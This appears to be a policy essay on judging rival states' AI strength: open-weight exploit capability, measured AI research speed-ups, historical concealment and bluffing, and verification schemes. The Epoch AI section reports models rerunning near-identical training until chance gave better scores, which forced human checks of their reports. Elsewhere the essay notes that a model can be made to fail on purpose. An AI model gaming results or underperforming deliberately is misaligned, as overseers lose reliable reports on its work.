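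*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that restricting such models no longer made sense. That was probably premature, because the following month Kimi K3 failed to take full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In September, though, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks too. Epoch AI's page on *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 built them for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

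The restricted release of Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders about five months to repair the flaws. The value of that time depends on how many they repaired. The leader's newer models may be far better, but GLM-5.3 is already good enough for attacks on anyone who has not installed the repairs. When the danger depends on a capability threshold, a lead provides safety only until a rival reaches that threshold, even if the leader is still many points ahead. The lead would be worth more if the leader could use the time to extend it, for example by automating research.

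A lead in the field also depends on how quickly each side's forces adopt new models. It equals the lead in models plus the follower's adoption time minus the leader's. A leader that is three months ahead in models but takes 12 months to adopt them is level with a follower that takes nine. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on more than the frontier, and Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If cheaper models let China's forces adopt AI nine months faster than America's, the difference would cancel every lead in the table of estimates.

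## Judging whether automated research is widening the lead

A leader that uses its models to do AI research may pull further ahead of its followers. The rate depends on its research speed-up, which is the pace of AI progress with AI assistance divided by the pace without it. At a speed-up of 2, a laboratory makes in one year the progress that would take two years without AI assistance. The best public evidence, from November 2026, implies a speed-up of about 1.7 at one American laboratory. The true figure could plausibly be as low as 1.2 or as high as 2.4, and those two values would produce very different forecasts.

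### Faster coding and faster progress

Companies more often publish other figures, such as the share of their code written by AI. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that this share rose at Google from 25% of new code in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%. The figure measures how much Google's developers use AI, but not how much sooner they finish, because a draft that takes an hour to repair counts the same as one that works at once.

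Hours saved are a better measure, but they can still mislead. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT of how scientists use AI. In it, 637 American and British scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. That would let them do at most about 1.2 times as much work in a 40-hour week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk, so testing seems to be holding many of them back.

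AI research has the same problem, because some steps speed up far more than others. If coding takes up a fraction f of a project and AI makes it k times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

Suppose coding takes 40% of the time on a research project. Making it ten times faster would speed up the whole project by a factor of 1.56. Even instant coding would raise that only to 1.67, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for results and check them.

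The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they may try ideas they would once have skipped when code takes less effort to write. Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, considers what a large rise in code output at Anthropic implies. If other work used to take half of researchers' time and is a strict bottleneck, useful code output can at most double. A larger rise would mean either that the bottleneck is less strict or that much of the extra code has little value. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with these assumptions.

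Compute can also limit the pace, because experiments need chips. Suppose progress depends equally on researchers' output and on compute, so that the pace is the square root of their product. With no more chips, making researchers 1.7 times as productive would raise the pace only 1.3-fold. To raise it 1.7-fold, they would have to be 2.9 times as productive. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, likewise warn that speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold is a much bigger deal than making researchers 1.7 times as productive.

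### How the lead grows

Suppose a leader starts six months ahead of a follower that progresses at the normal pace. If the leader's speed-up is s, its lead after a year, in months, is

6 + 12 × (s − 1)

The lead is still 6 months if s is 1.0, but grows to 12 months if s is 1.5 and 18 months if s is 2.0. An error in s, which few outsiders can see, could therefore triple the forecast.

The follower may speed up too. The last column of the table shows how long it would then need, at its own pace, to reach the leader's year-end level.

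| Leader's speed-up | Follower's speed-up | Gap after a year, in months of normal progress | Months the follower needs to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 18 | 18 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 6 | 3 |

If the follower starts six months behind and both sides double their pace, it is only three months behind at the end of the year. Any widening of the lead comes from the difference between the two speed-ups, so judging it requires an estimate for both sides.

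Copying can also undo much of the leader's gain. Suppose that for a year the leader works at double pace and the follower at normal pace, but at the end of the year the follower obtains everything the leader had three months earlier. The gap falls from 18 months of normal progress to six. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI able to replace human AI researchers, and perhaps the trained model itself. But with a seventh of America's compute, China could run far fewer copies of the model.

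If analysts measured a lead by how long ago the leader reached the follower's current score, they would be slow to see that the lead was growing. In the case where only the leader doubles its pace, the leader passed the follower's current score nine months before the end of the year, so analysts would report a nine-month lead. But the follower, at its own pace, would need 18 months to reach the leader's current level.

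All these figures assume a constant speed-up. If better models make research faster still, so that the leader's speed-up rises steadily from 2 to 4 over the year, the lead reaches 30 months.

### A direct measurement at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct study so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

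METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

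METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. If a follower kept to the earlier pace, a six-month lead would grow in a year to about 10 months at 1.3 times and 30 months at 3 times.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of this acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has raised the pace 1.7-fold, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. Raising METR's low and high figures to the same power gives 1.2 and 2.4. The total pace determines how far Anthropic pulls ahead this year, whatever the cause, but AI's contribution matters more for later years because better models could increase it further.

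The 80% is the least well-supported number in this reasoning. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, points out that Epoch AI's index also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, when models could do little research by themselves. So the pace can double for reasons other than automated research. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a government that obtained it might not reach a firm answer.

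### Evidence of a smaller effect

Public research records show less change. A METR note, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), examined several long series of discoveries for changes in pace. By August 2026, discoveries of mathematical results and software vulnerabilities had clearly accelerated, but improvements to algorithms had not. Two of the series track how efficiently programmers can train small models, and these showed no clear change even though they included contributions from AI. METR found this puzzling, since in January other researchers had used AI to improve on the best known solutions to five optimisation problems. Leading laboratories may be keeping their best methods private, in which case public records would miss them.

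In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models can do a whole research project. It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. Each had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with those of a recent human paper that neither model had seen. The better of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the paper's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, so people had to check everything the models reported.

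Epoch AI's test covered one task, and newer models have since come out. It also measured something different from METR's study. A model that cannot complete a project alone may still speed up a team that can, so Epoch AI's result is compatible with a speed-up of 1.7. The test is better evidence against full automation than against a speed-up, and it shows why human review could remain a bottleneck.

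Google DeepMind's own accounts are harder to reconcile. Its safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

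*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports a 29 November interview with the *Financial Times*. In it, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release. Google had released three more Gemini 4 models since the October report, so the situation may have changed. AI could also have been a major factor in those models without yet raising the overall pace by much. But a company has reason to play down acceleration in a safety report and to impress investors in a newspaper interview. The October finding deserves more weight because it draws on a record of measurements, though it is two months old.

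### Forecasts

Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose expectations have changed a lot in a year. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight change. In November, all the forecasters concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

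The group's August forecasting method, for example, subtracts 1 from the speed-up that AI gives to coding and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling at a constant rate. If the speed-up had gone from 1.25 to 1.5 in six months, the remainder would have doubled from 0.25 to 0.5. Two more doublings over the next year would bring the speed-up to 3. If the first figure had been 1.4 instead, the remainder would have grown only from 0.4 to 0.5, and the forecast for the same date would be about 1.8.

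In November the group used several methods to forecast the date. Extending the recent rate of progress gave July or September 2027, depending on how the forecasters handled uncertainty. Extending employees' own estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that matched a speed-up of 1.7, gave February 2027.

These methods provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests, because several rely on data from Anthropic. METR's study was the biggest reason for the change. Before it, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The model may have been wrong, but a surprising result is also a reason to double-check the measurement. If METR's figure is too high, several of the forecasts are too early.

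Researchers also disagree about whether progress will accelerate further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop a further acceleration. UK AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, is more cautious, noting that progress could slow down as well as speed up. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report on an expert workshop, sets out the assumptions behind disagreements about how far automation could go. A government that relies on one forecaster therefore also relies on that forecaster's assumptions.

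### What outsiders can observe

Most governments will never get METR's access, so they have to use indirect signs.

Release intervals are public, but they reflect business decisions as well as research. Google went more than seven months without releasing a model above its smaller Flash class. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis wrote that Google's chances of reaching the frontier again had dropped to zero, citing staff departures and poor allocation of compute. Weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored the new model level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google then released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Anyone counting releases would have seen a collapse and then a surge, while Google's internal index was rising steadily.

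Compute assigned to research would be a more useful sign, since a laboratory that expects its automated researchers to be productive should give them more chips. In *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026), Kavukcuoglu describes AI agents that control part of the laboratory's compute and run experiments for the next Gemini model. Google DeepMind has not disclosed how much they control. Satellite images cannot show this, because the same building can serve customers one day and run experiments the next. More research compute may also mean bigger experiments instead of faster progress.

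Staff surveys measure research more directly, but people judge their own productivity poorly. In one Anthropic survey, heavy users of AI reported a median productivity gain of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times. A forum commenter, wunan, suspects that these figures are inflated and cites an earlier METR study in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) concluded that the results of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

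Revenue is also visible, but a rise in its growth rate can be mistaken for faster progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The combined rate rose because Anthropic's share of the total increased, even though neither company had sped up.

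Mandatory reports could provide what the other signs lack, if governments specified the measurements and had someone check them. Current reports leave companies considerable discretion. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version was less certain and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was true of that indicator, but "about 2" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

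Companies' investor filings can also differ from their public safety reports. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the earlier pace with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met it. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might happen, so a filing may overstate a risk that a public safety report understates. A foreign government may learn more from changes in one company's wording over time than from comparing companies.

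### Why growth can matter more than present strength

An alliance has to work for years, so judging by today's balance of power can mislead its members. Suppose the leader is six months ahead in models, but its armed forces take nine months to adopt a new model, while the follower's adopt one immediately. The leader's forces are then three months behind the follower's. If research speeds up by a factor of 2 for the leader from now on and not at all for the follower, the two sides' forces will be level after one year, and the leader's will be 12 months ahead after two. A third state that looked only at today's forces would misjudge which side it will later need help against.

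Expected growth also affects when to decide. If the leader's speed-up is close to 1, a government can wait a year for better evidence without losing much. If it is 2 and the follower cannot keep up, a coalition strong enough today may be too weak by the time its members agree. Waiting also gives other states time to act on their own forecasts. Walt expects states to balance when the outcome is still in doubt, so potential partners who believe the leader is about to pull away may side with it now, even if they are wrong. An expected shift in power can also tempt the declining side to attack early.

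## Allowing for concealment and exaggeration

Much of what outsiders know about a rival's AI comes from the rival itself, which may want to look stronger or weaker than it is. Other governments can discount its statements or ask to verify them independently. But a check thorough enough to convince those governments may also reveal secrets that would help them attack the rival.

### Why states misstate their strength

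In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two governments would fight when they could avoid the cost of a war by agreeing on a settlement beforehand. In one example, two states dispute $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain it would win, war is worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can satisfy both.

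A deal is still possible when the two sides disagree less about power. With these costs, a peaceful split exists as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 140%. If a war cost each side only $5, the limit would be 110%. So when leaders expect a war to cost less, a smaller disagreement about who would win is enough to rule out a deal.

The two governments could in principle share what they know and agree on one estimate. Fearon argues that they often don't because each has private information and can gain by misstating it. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter challengers or win concessions. It may also hide its strength if disclosure would spoil a surprise attack or help an enemy prepare.

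Japan was in the second position in 1904. Russian leaders, like most European observers, were almost certain that Russia would win a war against Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately, so the two estimates added up to nearly 150%. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it could not persuade Russia that its estimate was wrong. The Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the war plan would have made it less likely to work. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked and won.

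### What a statement is worth

Fearon shows that an announcement gives the listener no information if the speaker can make it without sacrifice and would gain from making it whether or not it is true. If A takes less from B when B sounds strong, B will sound strong whether or not it is. So a government should treat a statement as evidence only if the speaker would have said something different had the opposite been true.

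An announcement by B usually provides some evidence, and how much depends on how much more likely B would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose C thinks there is a 50% chance that B has automated much of its AI research, and B announces that it has. If B would make this announcement 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, C should raise its estimate only to 53%. If B would make it only 10% of the time when it was false, C should raise its estimate to 90%.

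This rule favors admissions that hurt the speaker, such as the Nvidia chief executive's admission about smuggling. Company statements are harder to judge when both investors and regulators are listening, because an analyst must work out which audience each statement was meant for. The rule also doesn't help when speakers are sincerely wrong about their own strength.

A signal of strength is more convincing if a weaker state would not want to send it. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties and making public commitments that would lose a leader support at home if they proved false. An AI laboratory could solve a hard problem chosen by a sceptic, which a laboratory with a weak model couldn't do. This would show only the minimum the model can do. The laboratory can't easily prove that its model is weak, because it can make the model fail on purpose.

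### The missile gap

The American missile scare of 1957 to 1961 shows how large the errors can be. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country had "outstripped" the United States in developing ICBMs. In an interview reported in Time's *Russia Shooting Match*, he invited doubters to "a peaceful rocket contest just like a rifle-shooting match".

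American intelligence agencies then forecast a large Soviet force. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) gives most of the figures in this table.

| Date of estimate | Date it refers to | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 missiles (possible) |
| 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | 500 missiles (possible) |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers (probable) |
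| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |

Even the last figure was somewhat high. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the Soviet Union only ever deployed four missiles of its first type, the R-7, at its Plesetsk base. If so, the February 1960 forecast was 35 to 50 times the number deployed.

Khrushchev's boasts were weak evidence of how many missiles he had, because he would have made them with 10 or 500. Soviet secrecy was equally uninformative. CIA's *Soviet Propaganda Treatment of USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability* (1959) pointed out that withholding technical data on weapons was a traditional Soviet practice. A rocket contest would have shown that the missiles worked, which the Americans already knew from monitoring Soviet tests, but not how many there were.

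Khrushchev's wording was a better clue. A CIA study (1960) observed that when he described the threat to America in 1957, he was careful to include "submarine missiles and other means which now exist". He would have had less reason to mention these if he had thought his ICBMs were enough by themselves.

The estimators knew their evidence was poor. A draft briefing note from February 1961, reproduced in the CIA history, expressed reasonable confidence about the missile's range and design but called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". The agencies would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed some. The 1958 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, which the State Department later published, warned in a footnote that the estimators had picked the figures of 100 and 500 arbitrarily to illustrate what Soviet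 industry could do, not to forecast what it would do. This distinction disappeared from the public debate, and the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the gap as a comparison between planned American missiles and mistaken forecasts of Soviet ones.

The agencies also reasoned that a lack of evidence for deployment did not mean there was no deployment. The strength of that reasoning depends on how much of the likely area they had searched. If the Soviet Union had scattered twelve launch complexes at random, a search covering 5% of the area would miss all of them 54% of the time, while one covering half would miss them all about once in 4,000 times. The reasoning was sound while the agencies had searched little of the area, but the estimators then replaced the missing evidence with their own judgments of what Soviet leaders could build and would want. Those leaders had probably decided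 in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design.

Coverage improved in the summer of 1961, when the United States flew several successful Corona spy satellite missions, according to Weapons and Warfare. By September the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Their new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), also later published by the State Department, cut the figure to 10–25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, putting the number at about 50. It had an interest in making the Soviet threat look larger, since it operated America's own bombers and ICBMs.

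The same estimate confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. The agencies had been right about these. A West European government that feared Soviet missiles was therefore correct about the danger to itself, though it had been badly misled about the danger to the United States, its protector.

### When revealing a capability destroys it

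Concealment causes the opposite error. Some capabilities work only while the enemy is unaware of them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The United States kept its success secret because the Soviet Union could respond by making its submarines quieter. When a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets did respond, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost.

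However, a hidden capability cannot deter anyone. *Conceal or Reveal?* warns that if a state never reveals it, adversaries will be "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power". Potential allies will be unimpressed too. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that displays of strength help build coalitions, since people tend to side with likely winners. He cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked formidable because their missiles and guns stood on deck, while better American ships kept their missiles inside the hull.

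Green and Long offer a two-part test, based on whether the state could replace the capability if disclosure ruined it and whether the enemy could counter it quickly and cheaply. States should hide capabilities that are irreplaceable and easy to counter, but they can reveal ones that they can replace and that the enemy would be slow to counter. In 1983 the United States published intercepts of Soviet air-defence communications to prove that the Soviets were lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. It had other ways to listen, and changing the communications system would have been expensive for the Soviet Union. In a later article, Green and Long (2020) argue that states in a long peacetime rivalry are more likely to signal secret capabilities under these conditions.

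A large data centre is mostly safe to reveal. Satellites can see it anyway, and its chips work just as well once a rival knows about them. A rival can respond mainly by attacking the site or cutting off its supplies, so the owner has reason to publicise the centre's size but hide its weak points and any smuggled chips. C should therefore expect owners to overstate their data centres more often than they understate them.

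When an attack exploits a particular software flaw, the test usually favours secrecy, because the target can repair the flaw once it knows about it. A state's silence about such attacks is therefore no evidence that it has none. AI may change this by making flaws cheaper to replace. If a model can build a new attack for about $1,000, as GLM-5.3 did against the Firefox browser, a state loses less by demonstrating one. The ability to keep finding flaws then becomes more important to protect than any single flaw, but a state can advertise that ability without disclosing the flaws it plans to use.

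An unreleased model falls somewhere in between. It keeps working after a rival learns that it exists, but the news may prompt the rival to repair its networks, copy the approach or try to steal the model. Letting outsiders use the model also lets them distil it. A state can avoid much of this by publishing results while keeping the model and training methods secret. Green and Long describe a similar approach to stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth worked but fed it false information about how it worked. Holmes likewise recommends showing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details. C should therefore treat published results as a minimum estimate of capability, provided they have been independently checked.

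### Secret arming and preventive war

Secrecy can also lead to a war that neither side wanted. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, begin with a case in which two states, A and B, can each see what the other is building. If B started a weapons programme that would greatly shift the balance of power, A could attack before B finished. B knows this, so it does not start the programme, and there is no war.

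This threat no longer works reliably if B can hide the programme, because B may be tempted to complete it in secret and present A with the result. A knows this and sees only a noisy signal of what B is doing, so it may attack without conclusive evidence.

An example with invented numbers shows how A could attack by mistake. A thinks there is a 30% chance that B has a secret programme. A's intelligence service would detect a real programme 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that B has a programme falls to about 15%. If its detection rate were only 30%, finding nothing would reduce the chance only to 23%.

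Suppose a completed programme would do A 50 units of harm, a preventive war would do it 10, and the war would certainly end the programme. Attacking then makes sense if the chance that B has a programme is above 20%. A waits if it has the better intelligence service but attacks if it has the worse one, although B has no programme in 77% of the cases where it attacks. If the war would do A only 5 units of harm, the threshold falls to 10% and A attacks even with the better service, though B has no programme in 85% of those cases. An easy preventive war is therefore dangerous even for a state that is not arming. For simplicity, the example fixes the chance that B arms at 30%, whereas a real B would take A's likely response into account.

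Parts of this argument fit AI well. Governments can choose to invest in it, outsiders can't see most of the research, and a large speed-up in research could shift power quickly.

Other parts of the example fit AI badly. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. AI is an extreme case. A new data centre might serve customers, train a weapons model or do both, so A would get many false alarms, which the example rules out. Companies also build AI for profit. To reassure A, B might have to give up a large part of its economic growth, which is a much greater sacrifice than cancelling a weapon.

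An attack might not end the programme. Bombing a data centre would delay training, but copies of finished models could survive elsewhere. The data centre might also be in a third country. Between two nuclear powers, open war would probably do far more harm than it could prevent, so a state that wants to hold back a rival's programme seems more likely to use sabotage.

Better information would remove only part of the danger. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligent AI and treats private information as a smaller problem than the inability to make binding promises. Even if A knew exactly how far ahead B was, A might attack because B could not guarantee how it would behave once it was much stronger.

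### Inspections that help an attacker

States rarely let each other's inspectors in, even when secrecy is dangerous. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why. Inspections have to reveal enough for A to catch cheating, but not so much that A would rather use what it learned to attack or out-arm B. Suppose A needs at least a 70% chance of detecting a violation, but any inspections that give it more than a 50% chance would also show it how to destroy B's forces. Then no level of inspection is acceptable to both states.

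Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond whether B was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. B could open up completely without risk, A would detect any violation at once, and both would save the cost of arming.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of failure. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The most contested sites were the presidential palaces, where Saddam Hussein lived, and the offices of the agency that both hid weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore had good reason to obstruct inspectors even without weapons, which made the obstruction weak evidence that it had them. American officials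 nonetheless took it as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman reject the more common explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might have such weapons, citing research that found no evidence for it.

Inspections can also reveal weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the number of large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies, which would have needed inspections. Britain objected partly because inspectors would discover how low its stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France would then have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. C should consider that a potential partner may be concealing weakness from its friends as well as its enemies.

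A narrower inspection can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty provided for more limited inspections. For one missile factory, the Americans devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

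AI resembles both the warships and the aircraft. Outsiders can count large data centres much as spies once counted battleships. But to learn what the chips are doing, inspectors would have to go where a laboratory keeps its models, its training methods and perhaps its military customers' data.

### Four ways to check a rival's AI

The main proposals for verification differ in what they reveal and who learns it.

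| Method | What it reveals | To whom | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Number, type, owner and location of chips | Whoever keeps the register | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is used for |
| Site inspection | Installed chips, building layout, power supply and security | Inspectors, and any government that recruits one | Undeclared sites |
| Hardware guarantees | Chosen facts about how a chip has been used | Whoever receives the reports | Chips without the device, and chips somebody has altered |
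| Outside evaluators | Model capability and research practices | Evaluators in detail, the public in part | Models and projects outside the agreed scope |

Chip registration is the least intrusive because it doesn't reveal what the chips are computing. It would still give an attacker a list of targets, so a state might agree to report totals but not addresses. Site inspections could check the register, but they have the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, and an inspector can learn little about what chips are computing by looking at them.

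Hardware guarantees would work more like the missile sensor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes adding a small security processor to each AI chip that could produce checkable reports of what the chip has done. In principle, a rival could learn, without seeing the model, that a data centre had kept to an agreed limit. The paper also proposes an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres.

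Both sides would have to trust the security processor, and each would suspect the other of building in a hidden weakness. One solution is for two rival blocs to each supply a processor, with the chip locking if the processors' outputs differ. An international body would also test a sample of finished devices. If it tested one in 1,000, it would have a 63% chance of catching at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000, but only about a 10% chance with a batch of 100. Sampling could therefore deter cheating on the scale needed to train a frontier model, but it would do little to prevent the theft of a finished model, since a single compromised device might be enough to extract one.

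### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators already have some access to AI companies. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

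This is an improvement for the public, because a company can no longer choose alone which findings to release. A rival state would learn less, by the same rule that applies to statements. Suppose the United States had a secret military model that was far better than anything Anthropic or OpenAI sells. The evaluators' reports could be the same as if the model didn't exist, because nobody asked the evaluators to look for it. So the reports are evidence about the systems the evaluators examined, but hardly any evidence about the total strength of the United States.

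Redactions are a bigger problem for a rival government than for the public. A rival that wants to know how fast Anthropic is improving needs the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's October study, but rivals are the readers Anthropic would least want to see it.

A rival might also doubt the evaluators. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying, which would protect the state's other secrets. This works only if both sides believe the monitor is impartial and that neither side's spies can infiltrate it. METR's independence from Anthropic may satisfy American readers, but a Chinese official would also want to know whether METR was independent of the American government. Neither company's arrangement was designed to prove that.

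Allies may be able to learn more. In 1904 the British, who had recently allied with Japan, understood its army better than other Europeans did. If C were considering an alliance with A, it could ask to see the unredacted evidence or have its own experts test A's models. A refusal would be hard to interpret, because A might be hiding a weakness, as Britain did, or just protecting a valuable secret.

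## Combining the estimates for a state and a coalition

An alliance decision requires one overall judgment, but the estimates come in different units, such as dollars, chips and months. Any total therefore depends on how much weight each estimate gets. In the example, B and C together can match A only if compute counts for less than about a fifth of national power. Nobody knows the right weight, so analysts should report the weight at which the answer changes instead of a single score. A coalition's total is harder to estimate than a single state's, because allies may withhold what they have or supply what the others lack.

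### The objection to a single total

Kitchen argues that different kinds of power have no common unit. A navy, a dominant currency and a leading AI laboratory do different things, and a government can't easily convert one into another. Anyone who adds them up has to choose weights that are essentially arbitrary. Kitchen prefers to assess one domain at a time, meaning the aspect of another state's behaviour that a government wants to affect. He suggests asking four questions about each domain:

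- How does the thing being measured lead to power over the other state?
- What counts as an advantage: being first, being far ahead or controlling a chokepoint?
- Which statistic fits best, for example a total, a share or an amount per person?
- Are there good data on the resource itself, or only on a stand-in for it?

Suppose C wants to know whether A could use AI to shut down C's power grid. More chips would let A train better models and attempt more attacks, but an attack works only if C has left a flaw unrepaired, so A's share of compute would be a poor guide to its power here. It would be a much better guide for automated research, where more chips allow more experiments. In attacks on the grid, a lead in AI matters mainly in a race to find new flaws. The best statistic is probably the success rate of A's models against networks like C's, together with the cost of each attempt. C could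 get reasonable data on A's public models but not on its secret ones.

This is a sound way to study a rival, but it doesn't tell C whether to sign a treaty. C has to decide whether it and B are strong enough overall, and leaving compute out of that judgment gives it a weight of zero. Kitchen accepts that totals might work if all power served a single purpose, and that an analyst could combine naval, land and cyber forces given a clear estimate of the fighting to expect. An alliance decision nearly meets both conditions, because C knows its opponent and its aim.

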